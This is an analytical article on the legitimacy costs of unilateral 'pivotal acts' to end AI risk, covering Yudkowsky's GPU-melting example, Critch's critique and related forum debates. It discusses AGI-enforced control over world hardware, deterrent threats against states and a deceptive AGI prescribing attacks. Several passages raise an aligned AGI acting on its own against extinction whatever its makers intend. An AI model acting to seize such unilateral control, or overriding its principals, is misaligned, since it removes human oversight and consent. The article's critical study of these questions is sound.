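# Legitimacy costs of unilateral pivotal acts to end AI risk

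## Pivotal acts, consent and legitimacy

A pivotal act is a single action, usually imagined as done with powerful artificial intelligence, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The stock example is an action that stops anyone from building an AI that would kill everyone. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Some proposed pivotal acts are unilateral, meaning that one company, state or small group would decide on them and carry them out without the agreement of those affected. The legitimacy cost of such an act is the trust, cooperation and willing compliance that the actor stands to lose.

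The argument for a pivotal act starts from a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky expects AGI to destroy humanity unless its makers align it, so that it reliably does what they intend even when it is very capable. Even if one developer succeeds, others will soon have the same technology, and one careless group is enough to kill everybody. Yudkowsky has spoken of three months or two years before too many actors hold the dangerous code. On this view, a careful developer would have to align its own AGI and also quickly keep the others from causing a catastrophe.

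### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky wrote an entry on the term in 2015 for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. At first, "pivotal" covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including an AI exterminating humanity or saving it. People kept needing a word for only the good events, so an editor narrowed the entry in November 2021 with Yudkowsky's agreement. The revised entry, *Pivotal act*, defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and uses a separate term for catastrophes.

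A metaphor on the same page illustrates how large the difference has to be. Someone deals from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is the end, and dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. An act that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

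Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, one that people should take special care not to stretch. He expects researchers and funders to be tempted to stretch it when someone shows that a project matters less than its advocates thought. The advocates can then argue that it is still "relevant" through a longer chain of effects. His example is a researcher who wants AI safety money for a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. The researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but the paper would be only one small influence among very many.

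One of the pools he names is the friendliness of nations toward each other. The guard against me-too arguments seems sensible as a rule for choosing research projects. It would be a poor rule for adding up a plan's downsides, though, because a unilateral act would reduce trust between states, possibly by a great deal.

The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that many people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there added that a delay can be pivotal if somebody also has a plan for using the time. If that plan needs humanity to survive for six years, for example, then a six-year delay is enough. Without a plan, the act only postpones the problem.

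Another commenter would rather drop the term "pivotal act". The commenter argued that engineers make nuclear power plants safe by adding layers of defence at many points so that failures do not spread, rather than through one strong intervention. On this view, armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but such acts contribute very little to nuclear safety. Someone replied that a general maxim about complex systems does not establish whether AGI is an exception, and that people who rely on it too heavily will die if it is. That is fair, but it shows only that a decisive act might be necessary. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defends the layered alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions each do a part.

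Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force, secrecy or acting alone. One of his examples is human intelligence enhancement that produces people significantly smarter than anyone alive, which a government could fund openly and offer to volunteers. In another, an AI helps to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to think about the alignment problem per calendar day. Other people might reasonably want a say in that project, but it doesn't require bombing or sabotage.

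Another entry on his list, an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, does raise the question of consent. In what he calls the nice case, the AI would do this only temporarily and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage", but the people harmed may disagree about what is acceptable. Destroying the world's AI chips raises the same question. Legitimacy costs therefore apply only to pivotal acts that impose something on people who have not agreed to it. The aim of stopping everyone can also be pursued by agreement. MIRI (2024) reported that in 2023 it had shifted to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

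### Ending the acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. In a strategy update, MIRI (2017) argued that a good long-run future requires ending this period before doing almost anything else. It reasoned that nobody can yet describe the best future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and fully solve the alignment problem. They cannot have one while some project might kill everyone next year, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under such pressure to turn out very badly.

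MIRI thought the most likely tool was a new technology that an early AGI would help develop. MIRI wanted developers to give that AGI only the capabilities needed for the job, because each further capability makes alignment harder.

This programme is more modest than taking over the world, which is a large part of its appeal. The actor would remove one danger and leave other questions, such as what humanity should value and how it should be governed, to everybody else. If the alternative really is that everyone dies, including the people who did not consent, then waiting for their agreement seems a poor way to respect them.

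MIRI also listed what a project would need before it could be trusted with the task: tight operational security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources and a heavy priority on alignment. These conditions all concern the project itself and do not include outsiders' agreement, which tight secrecy would make hard to seek. MIRI did not require the builder to act alone, and allowed that it might be a large multinational collaboration.

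A one-time act seems to need less consent than a government, which needs people's continued cooperation to do things like collect taxes. But how far an act is one-time depends on how long its effect lasts without maintenance. A solution to the alignment problem would last even if people resented how it was found, whereas people who still want destroyed hardware can build more. An act that only takes something away must therefore be repeated, or someone must prevent rebuilding until the plan for using the time has worked, which may take years.

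### The right to decide

Policing even one kind of research is a form of rule. Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses, both concerning the right to rule. Normative legitimacy is an actor's justified right to decide, whether or not people accept it. Descriptive legitimacy means that people do accept that right and comply for that reason. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) draws the same distinction but calls the descriptive sense "sociological". An actor can have one without the other, since a tyrant can be popular and a rescuer with a good case can be disbelieved.

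For Buchanan and Keohane, a legitimate ruler must be justified in acting, and the people under the rules must also have "content-independent" reasons to comply or at least not to interfere, meaning reasons that hold whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who agreed to the rules, for example, has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. Defending a pivotal act by its results therefore addresses only part of what legitimacy requires. Even if the act saved everyone and was justified for that reason, it does not obviously follow that the actor may afterwards tell people which computers they can build.

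Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of states is enough to make a global institution legitimate, since many governments oppress their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and since a weak state that would suffer badly by staying out has hardly joined voluntarily. They also reject a rule that every state must consent, because it would give tyrannies a veto. A defender of acting alone can use that point to argue that a lack of universal agreement does not by itself make an act illegitimate. Yet they keep a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies go on consenting to it, and a unilateral actor fails that test by definition. They developed this standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which states set up by treaty. Applying it to a company with an AGI is an extrapolation, though I see no reason why the standard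 should be lower for an actor that uses force.

Descriptive legitimacy has more practical importance. Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) separates three reasons people obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. A ruler who relies on fear must spend heavily on enforcement and surveillance and should expect disobedience whenever nobody is watching. Each use of coercion also breeds resentment, which makes people less likely to comply without it next time.

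An example with invented numbers shows how legitimacy can reduce the need for inspections. Suppose that a ban on training certain AI systems covers 1,000 data centres, that cheating is worth 10 to an operator, and that the penalty is 40. Operators who care only about the payoff will obey if the chance of getting caught is above one in four, so inspectors must watch about 250 sites at any time. Now suppose that most people in the industry think the ban is right, and that insiders would report one cheat in five. Inspectors then need to watch only about 63 sites for the same chance of detection. If inspections lapse for a month, operators who obeyed only out of fear will cheat, while those who accept the ban will still comply.

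The example also shows a limit. If a single cheat can end the world, then 950 willing operators out of 1,000 are not enough, and somebody has to be able to stop the other fifty by force. Legitimacy makes that job easier but still leaves it to be done. Hurd was describing ideal types, and he concedes that an observer can rarely tell from behaviour alone which motive is at work. He also notes that legitimacy takes more to establish than coercion in the short run, which is the period that matters most to someone facing extinction in two years. And he grants that many orders people now accept began in coercion, perhaps including all modern liberal democracies. A pivotal actor could hope for the same, but it is unclear how long acceptance would take or whether it would come in time.

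### When the cost falls

An actor can pay for the lack of consent at three different times.

An actor planning a unilateral pivotal act loses trust even if the act never happens. Rivals and governments that learn of the plan, or suspect it, have reason to hide or rush their own work, or to refuse to cooperate on safety. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) focuses mainly on the harm done by the intention alone.

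When the act happens, the cost is backlash, in the form of retaliation, resistance, and lost allies. This is the cost most people think of, and the one an actor might be able to suppress if it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

After a unilateral pivotal act, the actor has to govern people it has antagonised. This problem is easy to underrate, because the purpose of ending the acute risk period was to gain a stable time for thinking and hard research. Hurd observes that coercion is unsuited to activities that need creativity or enthusiasm from the people under it. An actor who wins the stable period by force may find that the people whose help it needs most are the least willing to give it.

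Seven cases bear on these costs. The proposals to destroy the world's AI chips and to have an AI company shut down its rivals make the argument for acting alone most openly. The conduct of AI companies and the plans for one country to win the AI race involve actors who could come close to trying it. The American nuclear monopoly and the air strikes on Iraq and Iran provide a historical record, which AI does not yet have. At MIRI, people who once supported acting alone came to seek consent through an agreed halt.

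## The proposal to destroy the world's AI chips

The best-known example of a unilateral pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs, the graphics chips that developers use to train AI. A developer with an aligned AGI would have it design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, find the chips and melt them. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this example in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo about how hard alignment is. Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, said he was quite uncertain how the geopolitics of such a moment would work.

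Yudkowsky uses melting GPUs as a stand-in for another act, which he has in mind but does not name. He thinks the stand-in would be needlessly hard to align, because the machines would have to work outdoors among bacteria, people and vital infrastructure without harming any of them. But he thinks it requires about the right amount of power and, like the real act, is outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming extreme. He does not propose to melt GPUs, and can say so when somebody is outraged by the example.

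One critic wondered whether that answer had ever reassured anybody, since Yudkowsky says openly that the act he does favour is also unacceptable. Someone else found it reassuring because the indirection makes clear that the discussion is theoretical. The unnamed act raises a harder problem of consent than melting chips does, because people know what they would lose with the chips but can't agree or object to an act without knowing what it is. Secrecy may be necessary, since rivals could copy a published plan or prepare against it, but outsiders have to trust that a good plan exists. One outsider said he had to allow some probability that MIRI was deluding itself.

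### Why consent comes to look dispensable

Several of Yudkowsky's claims together make a case for acting without consent. He says that one unaligned AGI would kill everyone, wherever its makers live, that more groups become able to build one as time passes, that no mild measure would stop them all, and that governments will not understand the danger in time. He also says that the people building AGI are already risking everyone's lives without asking, so it seems odd to demand that whoever stops them ask first. Apart from this last point, which is a moral one, his claims are predictions about technology and politics, and each could be wrong.

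To illustrate how an AGI might kill everyone, Yudkowsky imagines one that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds machines to kill everybody at once. A partly sympathetic reader asked for an argument that did not depend on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's belief that humanity gets no second try matters more for consent, because if people survived the first dangerous failure, governments would have a warning, and anyone seeking their agreement would have evidence to show them. Ngo thought AIs might become much better than humans at understanding the world without becoming as good at pursuing goals in it, which would make a survivable period more likely. Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities overlap too much for one to advance that far without the other, just as a system that drives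 red cars very well would have nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky argued that more groups will become able to build AGI because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimated that five more groups would be able to build it within two years of the first. If the strongest groups held back, he argued, that would only delay the problem unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. How fast the number of groups grows depends on how much specialised hardware an AGI needs, which nobody knows. Melting GPUs makes sense only if it needs a lot, but in that case builders would need large clusters of chips from a few factories, and inspectors could monitor those too. A defender could answer that a swarm of machines would also reach hidden clusters in countries that refuse inspectors. That is a real advantage, but it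 is a reason to override the countries that refuse, and it would still be worth asking the others.

The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is the main reason a technical problem becomes a question of force. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, and that would still prevent every other AGI project from destroying the world a year later. Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists. If people could do it without an AI, they should do it now, and nobody has found it. If they need an AI because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop, then the AI must be able to work out things its makers can't, so it is not weak enough to be safe. As an example of a measure too mild to work, he describes an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which would not stop Facebook's AI lab or an open-source group. Ngo suggested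 an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky answered that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would drop everything else to work on that, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics.

The evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is that a fairly small group of people looked for one and did not find it. One good counterexample would refute the claim, so the claim's defenders are right to ask critics for one. Even if the claim is true, it covers only single acts. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a critic complained that the definition rules out considering, say, a process with an 80% chance of getting another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Several such measures might together do what none could do alone. A defender replied that complicated plans have more points of failure, which is a real drawback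 but applies equally to a plan that involves self-copying machines. Critch, who wrote the post, accepts that weak pivotal acts do not exist and takes this as a reason for no single actor to try a strong one.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he saw nobody in charge who would understand why a pivotal act was necessary, and that he didn't expect the owners of the large AI labs to knowingly go along with one. He later came to support a treaty, so he no longer relies on this forecast as much. The forecast is also partly self-fulfilling, because a team that keeps its plans secret gives officials little to learn from. Officials who can't grasp the danger before the act probably won't grasp it afterwards either, especially if the act succeeds and prevents the catastrophe that would have proved the actor right. They will see an attack on an enormous amount of other people's property.

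### Gambling with other people's lives

The remaining claim is moral. A defender of Yudkowsky said that it makes no sense to accuse someone who saves the world of "going rogue" when the people about to destroy it are the rogues. This argument is quite strong when applied to AI developers. If somebody is doing something that will probably kill their neighbours, the neighbours may stop them without their agreement. The argument is weaker when applied to a hospital that uses GPUs to read scans, or a shipping firm that uses them to run its schedules, because the people there are also at risk and have done nothing to cause it.

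The actor would be gambling too. Yudkowsky compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless it is designed with safeguards and people maintain them. He has said that he would accept an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was explaining how low he sets the bar for successful alignment, and he thought that anyone who got that far could probably get below 5% with slightly more effort. Still, everyone the act is supposed to protect would bear that risk.

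A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the default danger. Let d be the chance that everyone dies if nobody acts, f the chance that the act itself kills everyone, and s the chance that it ends the danger if it does not. With the act, the total risk is f + (1 − f)(1 − s)d. This is lower than d when

f < sd / (1 − (1 − s)d).

Suppose the act has an even chance of ending the danger, so s is 0.5. Someone who thinks d is 95% should accept the act even if it has a 90% chance of killing everybody. Someone who thinks d is 20% should refuse it if that chance is above about 11%. The two could agree about the technology and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens without the act.

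Yudkowsky's defenders object to describing a pivotal act as a gamble. In the same comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one compared it to a specific key for a specific lock and said that most of humanity's hope lies in someone performing such an act. A critic in that exchange guessed that acts planned in this way had a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. When people who have thought about the question for a long time disagree this widely, an actor who goes ahead on a private estimate imposes both the estimate and the act on everyone else. An actor who is right about the danger saves lives by going ahead, but outsiders can't tell that actor from one who is wrong.

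### The day after

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, asked Yudkowsky in 2021 what would happen to the team once the GPUs had melted, and whether a major government or a coalition of governments would be backing the team. If not, he expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate the AGI, and force the team to use it for other goals. That could be worse than a failed act, because a government that had not understood the danger would own the most powerful AI in the world and its rivals would have lost their chips.

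Yudkowsky answered that, assuming alignment were solved, a team whose machines could find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things as well, or show convincingly that it could, and so would have a deterrent. But he did not see how anyone would get into that position in anything like the current world. His one hypothetical exception was Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI lab DeepMind, setting up a walled-off team or executing an "emergency pact" with the government of Singapore. He called getting into that position a further "sociological problem", one that looked much less impossible than alignment but that he did not know how to solve. He also said that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever it takes to stop things from falling apart immediately afterwards.

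Dai doubted that Singapore would be enough, because several major governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team from a small state. Singapore would also face great legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed other people's valuable property. Another participant pointed out that Singapore would be a less attractive target with an ally that could melt arbitrary objects, but was unsure by how much. Dai had not realised until this exchange that Yudkowsky's version of a pivotal act had a large political component. He worried that someone would solve alignment and the act would still fail because nobody had worked on the politics.

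The deterrent would make the team less legitimate. An AGI that only melts GPUs threatens one industry, but a team that protects itself by threatening to melt other things puts at risk whatever a government values, including its weapons and power stations. The world would be obeying out of fear, which Hurd describes as a resource-intensive way to get obedience. The team was supposed to remove one danger and leave everything else to humanity, but it would now need the ability to coerce every major state, even if it never intended to use that ability for anything else.

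In a similar argument about Iceland, a critic said that people would regard melting the GPUs as an extreme act of terrorism. The critic expected that the police would jail the team, the manufacturers would rebuild the chips, and AI safety would be taboo from then on. Yudkowsky answered that his example already includes the reaction of governments and interest groups, so if they bomb the servers or arrest the researchers, the attempt has failed and was never a pivotal act. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it makes survival a requirement for success without explaining how the team would survive.

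A defender suggested that the AGI might help its makers move to the Moon with ten years of supplies, or deep underground, where nobody could easily reach them. The defender also thought that the whole world might "roll over" for ten years or so in the face of such overwhelming force, and said that world powers had been surprisingly passive in comparable cases, but that a plan that did not depend on this would be better. In response to concerns about public anger, the defender argued that humanity would be alive and could spend twenty or a hundred years debating whether the act had been proper.

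The critic was unconvinced, with good reason. The point of buying time was to solve alignment properly, and the team needed collaborators for that. If scientists around the world decided that people who worry about AI were dangerous megalomaniacs, the team would lose those collaborators, and some of its own members might leave in disgust. A handful of people on the Moon, with the world against them, might not solve the problem. Neither of them was proposing to do any of this, and the critic said he would support such an act only if it were legal.

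Acting without consent may also make the technical problem harder. MIRI wanted to keep the first AGI's capabilities to a minimum, but a team that nobody has authorised needs an AGI that can also deal with commandos, missiles and political pressure. The critic thought that this would require the AGI to understand people quite well, while the defender hoped that distance would make it unnecessary. Either way, the AGI would have more to do than if the team had the backing of the major powers and could leave its defence to their armies.

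### Who holds the key

People could also rebuild the chips. A cruder example in the 2021 discussion was a nuclear weapon for every chip factory on Earth. The objection was that within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the old server farms run an AGI. Someone who expects to die within six months to two years might still accept this, because a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Yudkowsky wanted more than a delay. His machines would keep preventing anyone from networking more than one GPU, so that AGI development stopped "indefinitely pending an unlock" and not just for a brief and costly period.

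Somebody would have to decide on an unlock. Until then, one group would determine which computers people may build in every country, and it would have to keep up with evasion. Ordinary processors can do much of what GPUs do. Engineers could study how the machines tell a forbidden chip from a permitted one and design a chip that gets past them. Others could spread the work over many ordinary computers, as volunteer projects already do. The group could respond by widening the target, but that would do more damage to the economy, since firms run their supply chains on the same hardware. When a critic raised these points, the reply was that an actor with such abilities could make more moves to keep the upper hand. It probably could, but a long series of such moves amounts to a system of regulation.

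Critics therefore object that any true pivotal act would require the team to become a world government powered by AGI. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, which is sympathetic to pivotal acts, similarly argues that every one its author knows of must eventually produce a powerful controlling structure, and that starting the process that leads to the right one would already count as pivotal. "World government" is an exaggeration, since the team would enforce one rule and leave taxes, schools and borders alone, and a narrow rule gives people fewer reasons to resent it. But the rule would apply everywhere, people could not appeal to a court or vote the enforcers out, and the team would have to keep the means to coerce any state that resisted.

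If durable machines enforce the rule without staff, the team doesn't have to win anyone's cooperation, and it can promise never to do anything but destroy GPUs. But the Iceland critic pointed out that if the police arrested the team, the swarm would go on destroying GPUs with nobody in control of it, unless its makers had set a timer or conditions in advance. People would have nobody to complain to, and they could not amend the rule when circumstances changed, for instance if someone solved alignment early and wanted to build a safe AI.

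Yudkowsky's best reply is that his critics' proposals need enforcement too. Critch had suggested a world with much better computer security and a distributed network of electromagnetic emitters that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the "global dictatorship" behind these emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, because vague proposals sound gentler than they are. His objection to vagueness is a good one, and anyone who defends the emitters should answer his questions. But consent still makes a difference. If states can inspect, amend and leave an enforcement system, the people under it have a reason to report cheats besides fear of punishment, even if it uses the same emitters as a system without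 these rights.

### Fifty researchers in software

Yudkowsky's example of uploading fifty researchers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed avoids much of this trouble, because no one loses any property or has an obvious reason to send soldiers. The upload doesn't by itself save or destroy the world, since the researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail. But they would no longer be limited to the speed of their competitors, and would have practically unlimited time to check their work. In three months, which Yudkowsky gives as the short end of the window, they would have 2,500 years of working time.

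Some people doubt that the example is feasible because running a human mind very fast is already a kind of superhuman AI, and more dangerous systems may exist by the time anybody can do it. One answer is that a limited AGI could design the scanners and fast computers without having genius-level ability in general. It would still have to master nanotechnology, however, and Yudkowsky considers that kind of engineering lethally dangerous, though less so than having an AI write AI code. Everyone on Earth would therefore still bear the risk of that one attempt without having been asked.

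The researchers would also gain power over everybody else. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* considers a single person who runs a million times faster, can make copies of themselves and can edit their own brain. It concludes that this person could probably gain enough control over the world to deal with every existential risk directly. A defender of pivotal acts who liked uploads because they are less destructive described thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers monitoring the world's AGI projects and intervening locally before anything dangerous happened. That is more targeted than melting every GPU, but neither a company whose project they interrupted nor its government would have agreed to it. The copies would enforce the same rule as the nanomachines, with better judgment about when to use force.

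Even if the fifty never interfered with another project, they would have to decide what counts as a solution, whether to trust it, and when to build the AI that relies on it. No parliament could follow their reasoning, because they would live through 27 years between one sitting and the next. The researchers' consent is also complicated. A volunteer can agree to the scan, but each copy wakes up inside a machine that other people own and has to rely on them not to pause, reset or delete it. Dai's question also applies here, since the nearest government could seize that machine with all fifty people running on it.

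Asking outsiders would delay the work much less in this case than in the others. If the researchers stopped every second day so that outsiders could read their work and object to it, they would still get more than 1,200 years of thought in three months, so lack of time would be a poor excuse for leaving everyone else out. Secrecy is a better excuse, because outside reviewers might leak the designs that made the upload possible, and a careless group could use them. An actor who gave that reason would need to explain why reviewers chosen by several governments and sworn to secrecy would be more dangerous than fifty people whom nobody can check.

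## An AI company that plans to shut down its rivals

Critics of the proposal to melt the world's chips mostly asked what would happen after a team had acted. In his April 2022 post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch looked at the years before, when a company would be hiring staff and working alongside other AI developers while planning to stop them all by force. He argues that such a plan does harm even if nobody ever carries it out. Most such plans would fail, since the company would have to build AGI, align it and use it successfully, but even a company that failed would have spent years frightening everybody else.

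Critch shares much of the worry behind the plan, including the fear that one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe AGI if they all keep running. He had heard dozens of people conclude from this that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to destroy its rivals' hardware. Some were joking, saying for instance that a lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it got AGI. He wanted them to stop because a listener who took them seriously could be badly frightened. At least a dozen others meant it. When he pressed them, they said that shutting down other labs was the only moral thing for a lab to do, and that it had to use force because it wouldn't happen otherwise. He said DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view.

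### Living with the plan

Critch uses "forcibly" to mean by any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A company could hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware without directly harming anyone. It could have its AGI generate mass media campaigns that get competitors shut down by legal means. Or it could demonstrate one of these powers and tell its competitors to shut down "or else".

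The media campaign differs from the other plans because a court or regulator would give the final order and nobody would sabotage anything. A commenter on the post suggested that AGI-driven propaganda might avoid angering governments, but acknowledged that this was not meant as a realistic plan. The campaign might even win real acceptance, with people complying because they thought the order was right. But the company would have manufactured that belief, and people would probably abandon it when they found out. After that, nobody would have much reason to believe the company's warnings about AI, including the true ones.

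A plan to shut down rivals causes problems from the hiring stage, because the company needs people who are willing to take, or at least tolerate, a very adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to struggle to trust neighbouring institutions or work with them in good faith, and expects those institutions to stop supporting the company. This hurts a company that cares about safety, because it may one day need a competitor to listen when it reports a dangerous flaw in a method they both use.

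The same attitude is hard to keep up inside the company. As the team grows and people move between it and other institutions, its members know each other less well and the sense of "us" against the world weakens. A new employee who questions the plan may look like an outsider or someone who will betray it. Critch predicts that the staff will get along badly and be hard to manage.

If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will have waited years to use it. They will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, and Critch thinks this will make it hard to stop them from doing something rash that raises the risk of extinction. This seems the most serious of the internal harms, because a team in a hurry is both more likely to get everyone killed and worse at judging that risk.

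Other companies would react too. They would see a winner-take-all contest and race to keep some control over the future and the ability to apply their own theories of alignment. They would also be afraid, because staff move between companies and a plan to invade other people's property will leak. Rivals may fear injury as well as damage to their machines, since an attack on hardware can accidentally hurt people nearby. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that both the racing and the fear lead to desperation, more risk-taking and less safety.

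All of this is prediction, based on Critch's general sense of how organisations behave. He knew of no company that had tried the plan, though the conduct of AI companies since then provides some evidence. One commenter doubted that the plan would add much to the race, because companies already have many other reasons to race. That seems right for companies that race out of ambition, but less so for those that race out of fear. A company racing for profit might gladly stop if a regulator stopped all its competitors at the same time, but one that expects a rival to attack its data centres has a reason to hide them, which would also hide them from the regulator.

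The same commenter also argued that the company may not get to decide whether its AGI carries out a pivotal act. An aligned AGI working on any large, long-term task would have a reason to prevent the end of the world, since that would ruin the task. It's unclear whether an AGI that knowingly allowed an avoidable extinction would count as aligned. Rivals can work this out too, so even a company that sincerely renounced pivotal acts could not fully reassure them. If so, some of the cost that Critch attributes to the intention comes with building a powerful aligned AGI, whatever its makers intend. This weakens his case against the intention, but it also means that a company's promise is not enough and that outsiders need a say in what its AGI may do.

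### Who should build the off switch

Supporters of the plan argue that disaster will follow if the first group with a safe AGI allows the other projects to continue. Critch accepts this argument but replaces "the group" with "the world". With this change, the group doesn't have to stop the other projects itself, because it can try to persuade other people to act.

Critch thinks a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it gets to AGI, and can persuade neutral but influential outsiders by demonstrating things they had not believed possible. The outsiders can then help make and carry out rules, so the company doesn't have to do everything alone at the last minute with a very powerful AI. Under his proposal, the technology industry would contribute advice and infrastructure instead of leaving regulation entirely to governments, but no one company would do all the work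 or make all the judgment calls.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency. His example is a non-nuclear device that gives off an electromagnetic pulse and can be deployed quickly and widely. Responders could use it if an AGI had leaked onto the internet, or if an irresponsible nation was developing one unsafely. Critch rejects Idea B, that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons. He suspects that well-meaning people end up endorsing it because burning out circuits is much nicer than using explosives or brainwashing campaigns.

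People let a fire brigade break down doors, but they would object if a company kept tools for breaking into its competitors' buildings. An AGI developer gains a great deal when its rivals shut down, so outsiders can't tell whether it is acting for safety or for market share. Critch also worries about having an AGI carry out an attack, or even prescribe one, because the AGI may be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understands. Even if humans carry out the AGI's plan themselves, they still depend on its honesty. A public agency, by contrast, could design and test its tools years before AGI exists, and many people could check them.

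Idea A still leaves a problem of consent. A government can rely on its laws and courts to shut down a company in its own territory, but if it burns out the computers of an irresponsible nation, it is using force on people who never accepted its authority. Somebody also has to decide which nations are irresponsible. Critch's distinction therefore settles the matter quite well for companies but only partly for states.

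One sympathetic commenter restated Critch's case by comparing two ways a company with AGI could put an off switch on the world's computers. It could get a legitimate authority to impose the switch, or it could manufacture its own authority to do so. On this reading, Critch claims that the first option is not so much harder than the second that a company would be justified in spending years planning the second. The commenter added that this could be true in some civilisations and false in others.

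Yudkowsky called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and said that if Critch achieved it, he would give him credit and change how he speaks of pivotal acts. Until then, he considered it a fairytale about a brighter world. Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet from outside the universe, but that he didn't think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. An outside bettor can't affect the result, but people who understand AI risk can affect what governments know about it. If they all decide that governments are hopeless, governments will learn about AI from people who are not worried.

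### The comparison with dangerous viruses

Yudkowsky had also told Critch to try for a ban on gain-of-function research, which he said should be vastly simpler. In this research, scientists give a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn about future epidemics. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had used the same example in his first objection to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He argued that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and plenty of scary demonstrations, but still had not banned it. He asked why a demonstration of AI capabilities would lead the world's governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI.

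Wentworth added that the virus problem is much easier than the AI problem. People know what plagues look like and why they are frightening, whereas the central problems with AI are hard to notice. Gain-of-function research also has no giant economic incentive behind it. Another commenter thought impressive demonstrations would do more to make people want AI than to make them regulate it. This commenter also asked Critch to name three of the "many viable options" he had mentioned, a reasonable request, since the post describes few of them.

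States also have an interest in their own survival, and gain-of-function research threatens individual people much more than it threatens governments. One reply to Wentworth suggested that officials might respond differently to a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow the government than to a paper about influenza. Critch similarly expects people to become easier to persuade as the technology gets scarier, because they will find it easier to imagine disasters involving very powerful AI. He advised anyone who had written off a particular group to check again from time to time.

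Both sides have since gained a little evidence. About a year after his first comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose "at least some Bayes points" (credit as a forecaster) because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities. He did not think he should lose many, since there was no ban and no sign of one. On viruses, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a United States policy of July 2026 that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at home or abroad. This includes work that could make an organism more harmful or more transmissible. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years, but some projects that might fall under the ban can still get funding after an independent review.

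That is more than Wentworth's comment suggested would happen, but the rule covers only one government's money and came four years after he wrote. It does not stop other countries or private funders. The response will look far too slow and narrow to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone within two years of its arrival, though someone who expects several decades of gradually worsening scares might find it mildly encouraging.

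### The missing comparison

Wentworth's main objection was that Critch had listed the problems of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing it to aiming for an agreed one. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act while ignoring the intentions leading up to it, which cause fear and panic at other institutions long before anyone acts. Wentworth understood the argument but still thought it didn't address whether aiming for a unilateral act lowers the chance of extinction much more than aiming for an agreed one. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others react, and that this outweighs every other consideration.

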